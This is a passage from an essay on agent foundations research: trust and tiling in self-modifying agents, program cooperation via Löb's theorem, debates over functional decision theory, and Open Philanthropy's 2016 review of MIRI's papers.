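The more recent *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats trust and updateless choice together. In the paper, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties *tiles* if agents with those properties are not motivated to change them. These agents maximise expected utility instead of requiring proof, so the paper can use Stuart Armstrong's 2013 point that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

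Their simplest theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that rewards depend on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without self-modification and gets the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

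An agent that decides one step at a time has to trust itself, but it can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If $q$ is the probability it assigns to its other choice being red, green is worth $10(1-q)$ dollars on average and red is worth $5q$. When $q$ is above two thirds, the agent presses red. It may do so both times and get \$5 when it could have had \$10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

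Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no wish to modify itself if it faces no problems of this kind, but they point out that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. In their most detailed theorem, the agent has to work out that interfering with its later self would not help. It does so knowing the rule its later self will follow, but not what that self will choose. The theorem still needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification can change only a single future response. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its best action as accurately as if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

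To replace that assumption they want a theory of reasoning with limited computation, and they start from logical induction. They would like an agent to use what it has computed unless it has a good reason not to. An example with ordinary evidence shows what they mean. A perfect predictor tosses a biased coin. On heads it asks you for \$10. On tails it pays you \$100 if you would have paid on heads. You have watched some practice tosses and can estimate the probability of heads, $p$. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should agree to pay when

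$$100(1-p) > 10p,$$

which means when $p$ is below $10/11$. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and treat the coin as fair.

Nobody has yet extended this to computation, partly because it is unclear what would count as an observation when a reasoner changes its beliefs by thinking longer, without receiving new evidence. The observation could be the reasoner's whole set of beliefs, but a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with this size problem. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about the remaining problems, and they expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

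Computer scientists have also returned to self-modification as a practical problem. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that one can still establish properties of the whole system. She thinks recent progress in verification and language models makes this worth trying. Löb's theorem need not be an obstacle if the proof checker stays fixed, but it matters again when the program tries to replace its checker with one at least as strong. The 2013 draft is still on reading lists, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, cites it, though a citation is weak evidence that anyone is using the result.

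### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs play a single prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This looks circular, and one might expect both to search in vain and then defect. But let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate. Their source code guarantees that

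$$\Box C_2 \to C_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box C_1 \to C_2.$$

If "$C_1$ and $C_2$" has a proof, then each half has one, so both programs cooperate and the statement is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "$C_1$ and $C_2$". Both programs find a proof and cooperate. A sound proof system cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate, so such a program cannot exploit either of them.

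Mihaly Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky published results of this kind in 2014. Earlier programs cooperated only if the opponent's code was identical to their own, so a trivial difference prevented cooperation. Cooperation by proof depends on the opponent's behavior, so programs with different code can still cooperate.

The original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, and a real program has to stop searching at some point. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version for bounded searches. Write $\Box_m P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $m$ characters", and let $P_k$ be a statement about programs with a limit that depends on $k$. Roughly, if $f$ grows fast enough and the system can prove

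$$\Box_{f(k)} P_k \to P_k$$

for all large $k$, then it can prove $P_k$ for all large $k$. So two programs with finite but generous limits will still cooperate, in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

The argument has the same form as the one that makes an agent take five dollars. In both cases, a proof of $P$ would cause the programs to make $P$ true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of $P$. Whether the result is welcome depends on which sentence the programs try to prove. A designer can therefore use the theorem to work out what a given program will do, but not to determine which conditionals an agent ought to use. That question doesn't arise for the cooperating programs because their programmers have already written the rule. Critch's version does bring the mathematics closer to programs that someone could run, which the theorems about reflective oracles don't.

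### A problem published for anyone to solve

Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, posed a question that mathematicians could attempt without any views about AI. The question, known as the converse Lawvere problem after the mathematician William Lawvere, is whether there is a topological space $X$ with a continuous map from $X$ onto the space of all continuous functions from $X$ to the interval $[0,1]$.

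Each point of $X$ can be interpreted as an agent. A continuous function from $X$ to $[0,1]$ is then a policy that gives a probability of cooperating with each possible opponent, with similar probabilities for similar opponents. The map assigns each agent its policy. If the map is surjective, each such policy has at least one agent that follows it.

If agents could only cooperate or defect, and every policy were allowed, this would be impossible. Write $f(x)(y)$ for what agent $x$ does to agent $y$, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Consider the policy of treating each $y$ in the opposite way to how $y$ treats its own copy. If some agent $c$ follows it, then

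$$f(c)(c) = 1 - f(c)(c),$$

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. With probabilities, $f(c)(c)$ can be one half. More generally, replace "the opposite" with any continuous function $g$ from $[0,1]$ to itself. The same reasoning gives $f(c)(c) = g(f(c)(c))$, so $g$ must leave some number unchanged. Lawvere's theorem is a general form of this argument. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every such $g$ does have a fixed point, so the contradiction disappears. But the absence of this contradiction doesn't show that a suitable $X$ exists, and that was the open question.

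The problem drew 24 comments on the Alignment Forum, including some from people outside MIRI. One of the commenters returned to it in 2020 in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, which links to a preprint claiming that no such space exists under the usual axioms of set theory. The proof relies on advanced set theory, including inner model theory, so few people interested in decision theory could check it. The claim shouldn't count as an established theorem unless specialists confirm it.

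Reflective oracles provide another kind of answer, with "continuous" replaced by "computable with the oracle". There is a single oracle-computable program $f(i,n)$ with random outputs such that, for every oracle-computable program $g(n)$ that outputs 0 or 1, some index $i$ gives $f(i,n)$ the same probabilities as $g(n)$ for every $n$. Every policy in this class therefore belongs to some agent, which is much the same result the topological space was supposed to provide, though it doesn't answer the question Garrabrant published. If the preprint is right, its negative answer rules out one way of modelling such agents, but reflective oracles already provide another. Garrabrant's question was definite, but settling it would have mattered less to the theory of agents than its statement suggests.

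### What had a definite statement

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that agent foundations had no theorems to prove. A proof can settle whether an agent can prove that its equal is safe, which bill a given program takes, whether two given programs cooperate, and whether Garrabrant's space exists. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, the announcement of the 2013 draft, conceded that solving the Löbian obstacle might not bring anyone closer to building safe AI, but defended the work by arguing that being able to state "crisp difficulties" is rare and valuable, because researchers can then find out whether a proof works.

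The field lacked a definition of what these exercises were meant to lead to. For trust in successors, it had a clear obstacle and a clear paradox, and when constructions got past both, researchers wrote new tests and then revised them. Demski and colleagues have since defined trust exactly, so it is now possible to prove that an agent has it. But they still judge their theorems by whether the agent trusts itself for the right reasons, and that standard remains partly informal.

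Logical counterfactuals were in a worse state, because researchers did not agree on what they were trying to define. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that its own decision procedure gives a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that they never explain how to work out what would follow from this mathematically impossible supposition. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes the other choice, which is possible. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, goes further in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, where she says she thinks MIRI and academic philosophers are both confused because they separate making a decision from learning the model it is based on. If Kosoy is right, there may be no separate theory of counterfactuals to find.

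## Philosophers on whether decision theory has a test of success

Functional decision theory depends on logical counterfactuals, which nobody has precisely defined. Its supporters still think they can show that it beats its rivals, because agents who follow it end up richer. If that argument works, decision theory has a test of success even where it hasn't been stated precisely.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

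The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already guessed what you will do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) specifies that she has been right 99% of the time.

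*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about your prospects. If you take one box, it is 99% likely to be full. If you take both, the opaque one is only 1% likely to be full. Your expected winnings in dollars are

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$
$$\text{two boxes: } 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so EDT says to take one. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what your act would bring about, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box. If $p$ is your probability that the box is full, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and two are worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $p$ is.

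EDT looks like the better theory here, but it seems to do worse in a medical case that Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it also get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth \$1,000 to you and escaping cancer \$1,000,000. Suppose that in all the records so far, everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did. Then the expected values under EDT are the same as before, 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking, so under EDT you should refrain. But refraining doesn't remove a lesion and only gives up \$1,000, so under CDT you should smoke.

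Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that EDT doesn't make this mistake, because people can notice their own craving. Once you know you have the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits smoking. But this version of EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### The richer-agent test

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that takes one box and smokes. All three theories choose the act $a$ with the highest value of

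$$\sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\, U(o_j),$$

where $U(o_j)$ is the utility of outcome $o_j$ and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)$ is its probability on the supposition that you do $a$. They differ over what to suppose. EDT treats the act as a piece of evidence. CDT imagines changing the physical act and whatever the act causes. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats your decision as the output of a mathematical function, and imagines that this function had a different output.

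Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. They think an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of her are in a similar position. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she therefore imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. The lesion contains no model of her, so she imagines it unchanged whether or not she smokes.

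Their test is the average utility an agent would get by facing a problem repeatedly. In the table, $V$ is the average value of the agent's chance of escaping cancer.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Average | Smoking lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | \$11,000 | Smokes | $V$ + \$1,000 |
| Evidential | Takes one box | \$990,000 | Refrains | $V$ |
| Functional | Takes one box | \$990,000 | Smokes | $V$ + \$1,000 |

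CDT and EDT agents both lose in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town if she believes that you will pay her \$1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for you as losing \$1,000,000. Once you are in town, paying her causes nothing good and is no longer evidence of anything good, so neither CDT agents nor EDT agents pay. Agents who can foresee this about themselves cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves almost all of them behind. FDT agents do pay once they are in town, so they can promise honestly and the driver rescues almost all of them.

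Levinstein and Soares (2020) make a similar case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, claiming that FDT solves the counterexamples to both of its rivals. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2015 that a CDT agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use, and some causal decision theorists accept that CDT doesn't.

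### What the comparison holds fixed

In the table, $V$ is the same for every theory, which assumes that the lesion is equally common among the followers of each. An evidential decision theorist could object that this removes the correlation that made her refrain. In the comparison for Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the contents of the box can vary with the theory. Anyone who uses this test needs a reason for treating the lesion and the money differently.

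Yudkowsky and Soares point to an important difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box if it came into force before the predictor made her prediction, because signing would cause the predictor to put in the million. The same agent would refuse a contract not to smoke, however early it came into force, because it could not prevent cancer.

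But a causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone. William MacAskill defends a position of this kind in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He distinguishes judging acts from judging what sort of person it is good to be, and proposes applying CDT to both. A disposition to cooperate may be the best one because of how others will treat you, even though defecting is the better act in a particular prisoner's dilemma. If FDT is a theory about which decision procedure to have, he says, it does not compete with CDT and EDT, which are theories about which acts are right.

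MacAskill also finds the phrase "gets the most utility" ambiguous, because Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use it to mean an agent's wealth over a lifetime, sometimes her average over many repetitions of one problem, and sometimes what she would get in other possible worlds. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on what world she lives in and how much you know about it. If you knew she didn't have a cancer-causing gene but she didn't know it, you would want her to follow CDT.

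Schwarz asks how a blackmail victim should measure success. Suppose that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer \$1, once, and that no one will ever be able to blackmail you again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers avoid people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose to avoid it. Among people in that situation, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if we also count all the occasions when nobody tried to blackmail them. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

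### A bomb in the box

In MacAskill's best-known example, you know what each choice will lead to. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs \$100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she had predicted this and put the bomb in the left-hand box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice won't affect anyone's later behaviour.

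FDT tells you to take the bomb. Let $D$ be the value in dollars of avoiding such a death. Before the predictor does anything, the expected costs of the two policies are roughly

$$\text{go left: } 10^{-24} \times D, \qquad \text{go right: } 100.$$

Going left is cheaper unless $D$ is above $10^{26}$ dollars. But you have seen the bomb and know that going left will kill you. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the act with the best outcome when the agent knows for certain what each act will lead to.

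In comments on the critique, Demski compared the objection to calling a bet irrational after losing it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favour. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that agents should be scored over that whole process. Scored this way, agents who go left keep their \$100 and almost never see a bomb.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges policies by the agent's original beliefs, makes this standard exact. Both the theory and the sense in which it is optimal are well defined for a single player whose choices and chance events can all be drawn on a tree diagram with known probabilities. MacAskill had objected that judging by original beliefs would make someone who once preferred avocado sandwiches keep choosing them after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski correctly replied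 that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by the original beliefs than "always choose avocado".

The bomb problem is harder to explain away. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to evaluate the choice from before the prediction or from the moment of choosing. Schwarz prefers the moment of choosing. He would compare theories across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and he expects selfish CDT agents to do better on this test, though he says he cannot prove it is the right one. UDT's optimality on tree diagrams doesn't settle the disagreement, because it assumes that choices should be evaluated from before the prediction.

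### Which things depend on the decision

The richer-agent test also needs someone to work out what an FDT agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to determine what depends on a decision function's output, and they call this FDT's main drawback. Schwarz points out how much the omission matters, because in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossible supposition. On the impossible supposition that FDT recommends two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Even if someone could prevent this, they would still have to decide whether to hold FDT's advice in other problems fixed. If they didn't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

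It is also unclear when a predictor counts as running your decision function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the foreign minus sign marks negative numbers, but the same thing if it marks positive ones. He concludes that the physical facts don't determine which algorithm a machine is running, and therefore don't determine what FDT recommends.

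And many predictors would not need to run anything like your algorithm. A predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An agent following FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT.

Demski accepts a good deal of this. He is willing to say that an agent should sometimes take both boxes against such a crude predictor, although MacAskill thinks that gives up much of the theory's motivation. He cites logical induction as progress on impossible suppositions, but grants that researchers have so far used it only to define something closer to EDT. He would consider the difficulty damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. A causal decision theorist also needs to know what would happen if she acted differently,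 and that supposition may be impossible too if the laws of physics determine her act.

That is a reasonable argument for working on the problem, but the definition is still missing. Schwarz denies that CDT has the same trouble. When he supposes that you take one box, he supposes that your decision process had that outcome, which is possible. FDT's advice is clear enough to evaluate when the relevant dependence is obvious, as with an exact copy of the agent. In most other cases it isn't, and neither Demski nor Yudkowsky and Soares claim otherwise.

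### Fair problems

No decision theory wins in every situation, because someone could pay a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, or reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a blog post, describes a hypothetical government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. A commenter objected that one can invent such a world to punish the followers of any theory, so the example counts against none of them.

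Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. They say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards people for taking one box, which anybody can do, regardless of how they reason.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often does best. If it means that the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box. On another reading, FDT wins in many fair problems, though not all, but Schwarz thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

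Yudkowsky and Soares found a further difficulty themselves. Suppose that someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent called Fiona. The rule depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and followers of other theories may win. A fair test would presumably pit each rival against a copy of that rival, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for converting Fiona's problem into the equivalent problem for a rival. Demski agreed that their paper should have included a setting with an exact definition of fairness. His tree diagrams cannot represent an unfair problem, because they contain nothing about how an agent reasons. This answers the objection only for those diagrams, which leave out logical uncertainty and problems with other players, and these were much of the reason for proposing FDT.

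Schwarz also has a case in which FDT seems to do worse than CDT by FDT's own test. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that they would make your life miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT you should have them. A CDT agent with the same father remains childless and happy. One of Schwarz's readers replied that following FDT makes your existence more likely. That is true only if your father's theory changes along with yours, so which theory does better depends on whether the comparison holds his theory fixed.

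### Wei Dai's second thoughts

Wei Dai, who invented UDT, suggested in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that his idea had made decision theory harder. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and he listed seven problems, most of them "wide open" as far as he knew. He wrote that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

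One of them bears directly on the richer-agent test. Suppose that a population consists mostly of UDT agents with a few CDT agents among them, that nobody can tell which are which, and that random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. Wei Dai observes that the CDT agents do better. With payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use elsewhere, two cooperators get \$1,000,000 each, two defectors get \$1,000 each, and a lone defector gets \$1,001,000 while the other player gets nothing. If 90% of the population follow UDT, the averages are

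$$\text{UDT: } 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$
$$\text{CDT: } 0.9 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 901{,}000$$

The UDT agents can't improve on this by defecting, because they all reason alike and would all defect, leaving everybody with \$1,000. Yet a population of only UDT agents would average \$1,000,000, while a population of only CDT agents would average \$1,000. Which theory does better therefore depends on whether we compare agents within a mixed population, where the CDT agents are richer, or compare the two separate populations.

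Another of Wei Dai's problems concerns values that refer to oneself, such as caring more about *me* than about an exact copy of me. UDT leaves such values out because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". A commenter on MacAskill's critique thinks this partly explains why the bomb example is persuasive. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person goes right, because a simulated person loses nothing by doing so and a real one avoids burning. UDT cannot recommend going right for this selfish reason, but humans do seem to be selfish in this way.

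Wei Dai also asks how people are supposed to use UDT. The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which makes its correlation with other agents a mathematical question, but people can't inspect themselves in this way.

### Two proposals from 2026

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists call one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He quotes examples from both camps, including Levinstein and Soares's statement that EDT gets some cases right that CDT gets wrong. He thinks that without a measure of performance, such claims risk being little more than opinion.

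He proposes comparing decision theories by the average utility a population, described by a causal model, would have if an intervention such as education made everyone follow a given theory. He also proposes a new theory, on which each agent maximises what she believes her own utility would be if she acted in a given way, and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions.

A measure like this makes it possible to prove that one theory beats another. But people must still agree on when the intervention happens, so the old dispute can return as a dispute about timing. Persuading people to take one box makes them richer if it happens before Newcomb's predictor examines them, but costs each of them \$1,000 if it happens afterwards.

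Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to settle the matter by describing Newcomb problems that could really happen. They don't need an uncanny predictor. If she is right with probability $R$, EDT recommends one box whenever

$$1{,}000{,}000R > 1{,}000{,}000(1-R) + 1{,}000,$$

which means whenever $R$ is above 50.05%. Statistical patterns among ordinary people could make a predictor at least that good. Neal hopes that once people picture such a set-up in detail, everyone will see that they should take both boxes.

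He argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts. If a simulated person would be conscious, as many philosophers of mind believe, you could not tell whether you were the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box. He concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. FDT as MacAskill reads it would therefore agree with CDT in both cases, taking both boxes against a predictor who relies on statistics and one box against a predictor who simulates you.

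Neal still relies on the reader's intuition as the test. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions about such cases because those intuitions change with the wording. They argue that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, yet many people would pay the driver in the first and take both boxes in the second.

### A missing test or an ordinary disagreement

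Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem without a consensus, most of them before MIRI existed. Philosophers dispute even the principle behind taking both boxes. Discussing Arif Ahmed's book on the subject, Schwarz states it as a rule against any act that you know would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to break.

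Examples that one side considers decisive often fail to persuade the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a man whom Death will meet tomorrow in whichever city he chooses, because Death can predict him perfectly. For \$1 he can buy a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escape. They say a CDT agent would refuse it, because CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so already assigns him at least an even chance of surviving without it. They consider this wildly irrational. Schwarz says he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer.

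It would therefore be unfair to hold MIRI to a standard that academic decision theory has not met. Philosophers can recognise good work without agreeing on which theory is right. Schwarz recommended that a journal let Yudkowsky and Soares revise and resubmit their paper, although he thought its conclusions were wrong. The editors rejected it, mainly, he says, because it wasn't presented clearly and accurately enough. Levinstein and Soares's paper appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's research for a funder, thought well of its work on decision theory.

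FDT is also incompletely specified for the problems that most interested MIRI, where agents resemble one another or know their own programs. No one can calculate what it recommends in those problems until someone says which facts depend on the decision, and more agreement among philosophers about rationality would not supply that information. By contrast, given a causal model and a set of probabilities, anyone can calculate what CDT or EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, and the argument is about whether to follow the advice. UDT is just as definite when applied to a tree diagram.

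*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the two camps as stuck at an impasse and notes that they are often said to be attempting different things. That seems to me only partly right, since Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that theirs is a theory of rational choice. But MIRI also wanted to know what sort of agent to build, and a designer could test answers to that question given a list of the situations the agent would face and how often it would face them. Schwarz thinks that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares about others, and MacAskill expects the best procedure to be a messy collection of rules suited to the agent's circumstances and computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the class of fair problems instead of such a list, but they could not define that class.

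## Expert reviews of the research in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends grants, tried to judge MIRI's research as a whole. It had begun to support work on the risks of advanced AI and had to decide how much MIRI should get. It explained its decision at some length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. No fuller outside assessment of agent foundations is on record, so Open Philanthropy's is the best evidence on whether competent outsiders could understand the problems and recognise a solution.

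### How the review worked

MIRI sent in five results from the previous 18 months. One was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a proof-checking program that reasons about its own logic. The other four dealt with logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Optimal Predictors* (an unfinished draft by Kosoy), the paper on learning with unbounded delays, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

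Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. The funder also hired eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each written paper went to two advisers and two outsiders, except the HOL paper, which went to only one outsider because few people had the right background. Logical induction was still confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and wrote their own reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, in particular how it might make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

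The narrow sample included nothing on decision theory or logical counterfactuals, where the problems were least clearly stated. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what one more researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work on which Christiano, its adviser, might have collaborated.

Soares had also put forward the grain of truth paper. He expected it to impress reviewers more than the HOL paper or Kosoy's draft, but they never reviewed it. That was a loss, because a referee could have checked it against Kalai and Lehrer's published conditions.

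### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Reviewers inside and outside the organisation found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the HOL paper was a notable exception. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

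The advisers also thought that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce roughly as much as the five results in one to three years, and that a student with a supervisor would be substantially more productive. This comparison is consistent with the charge that MIRI's problems were ill-posed, because one thing a good supervisor provides is a question that someone can finish and a sense of what would count as finishing it. But the advisers didn't draw that conclusion, and they were judging output, which can be slow even when the problem is clear.

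The funder had considered giving \$1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but it recommended \$500,000. MIRI's budget was then about \$2 million a year. Most of the funder's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about how to give AI systems the right values since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The funder also thought its own assessment might be wrong, since so few people were clearly qualified to make one. Among the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions for the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI, which may be because he understood the work best or because he shared more of its assumptions.

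### What the referees could check

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The referees could check the papers' statements and found specific faults, which shows that the statements were definite.

The HOL paper concerns programs that check mathematical proofs in higher-order logic. Suppose such a program should install a new version of itself only after proving the new version trustworthy, and the new version should be able to do the same with its successor. Because of the Löbian obstacle, each version has to trust a slightly weaker logic than its own. Fallenstein and Kumar's software sets up a tower of such logics, with as many levels as the user likes. This requires assuming that a series of extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals,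 exists. If a formula follows in the modelled logic from the assumption of $n$ such sets, the software can prove that the formula is true by assuming $n+1$ of them.

As far as the outside reviewer knew, no earlier system could support a tower of any depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a proof checker that could run inside the logic. Soares agreed and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because of rough edges in the HOL software.

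The paper on unbounded delays had a more serious problem. Its first outside reviewer wrote that the proofs did not establish the main theorem, and named the lemma at fault. One step used a bound of roughly the form

$$P(X \geq M) \leq b, \qquad b < 1,$$

where $X$ is a random total. The bound holds for any fixed number $M$, but the proof put a random quantity in the place of $M$. To show why this is not allowed, the reviewer considered the case where $M$ is $X$ itself. Then $X \geq M$ is certain and has probability 1, which is more than $b$. Another step needed certain quantities to depend only on earlier observations, although their definition involved the length of a sequence that later observations could affect.

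The reviewer suggested a repair for the first step and suspected that the whole proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor then published clarifications confirming that the quantities in the other step depended only on earlier observations.

Reviewers sometimes missed something in the paper. The same reviewer, for instance, asked why the paper had ignored the standard method of weighting forecasters by their records. Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. Anyone can check who was right by working through the example.

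### Why these properties?

The referees had more trouble deciding whether the theorems were worth proving. One condition in *Inductive Coherence* is that if each sentence in a sequence implies the next, their probabilities converge. An outside reviewer who was also studying how to make decisions with limited computation asked, "Why do we care about such sequences?" The reviewer saw no reason to expect real decision-makers to meet the condition or to benefit from meeting it.

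The same reviewer imagined someone who has to act on the algorithm's estimate after only a few steps. The estimate will eventually converge, but the reviewer strongly suspected that no procedure can determine how close it is to its limit. And if arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the sentence, it is unclear whether that limit measures any uncertainty that a decision-maker would care about.

Another reviewer of the paper called its importance "to a large extent a subjective question" and asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't. Soares agreed that the lack of such examples was a weakness.

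MIRI and its referees disagreed more sharply about speed. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, which makes it impractical on all but very small inputs, and a reviewer counted this against it. Soares replied that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so he saw the algorithm as progress mainly because it was computable. The reviewer was comparing it with practical methods, while Soares was comparing it with Solomonoff induction. Both were right by their own standards, but MIRI and its referees had not agreed beforehand which standard to apply, so these two groups, at least, had no shared test for success on the problem.

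The reviewer who found the gap in the delays paper also had a stronger objection, that the paper's question arises only because reasoners have limited computing power, but its answer assumes unlimited computing power. The reviewer called this "rather intriguing if not self-defeating". Soares could defend it only as a first step towards a theory of reasoners with limits, and the referees had no way to judge whether it was a step in the right direction.

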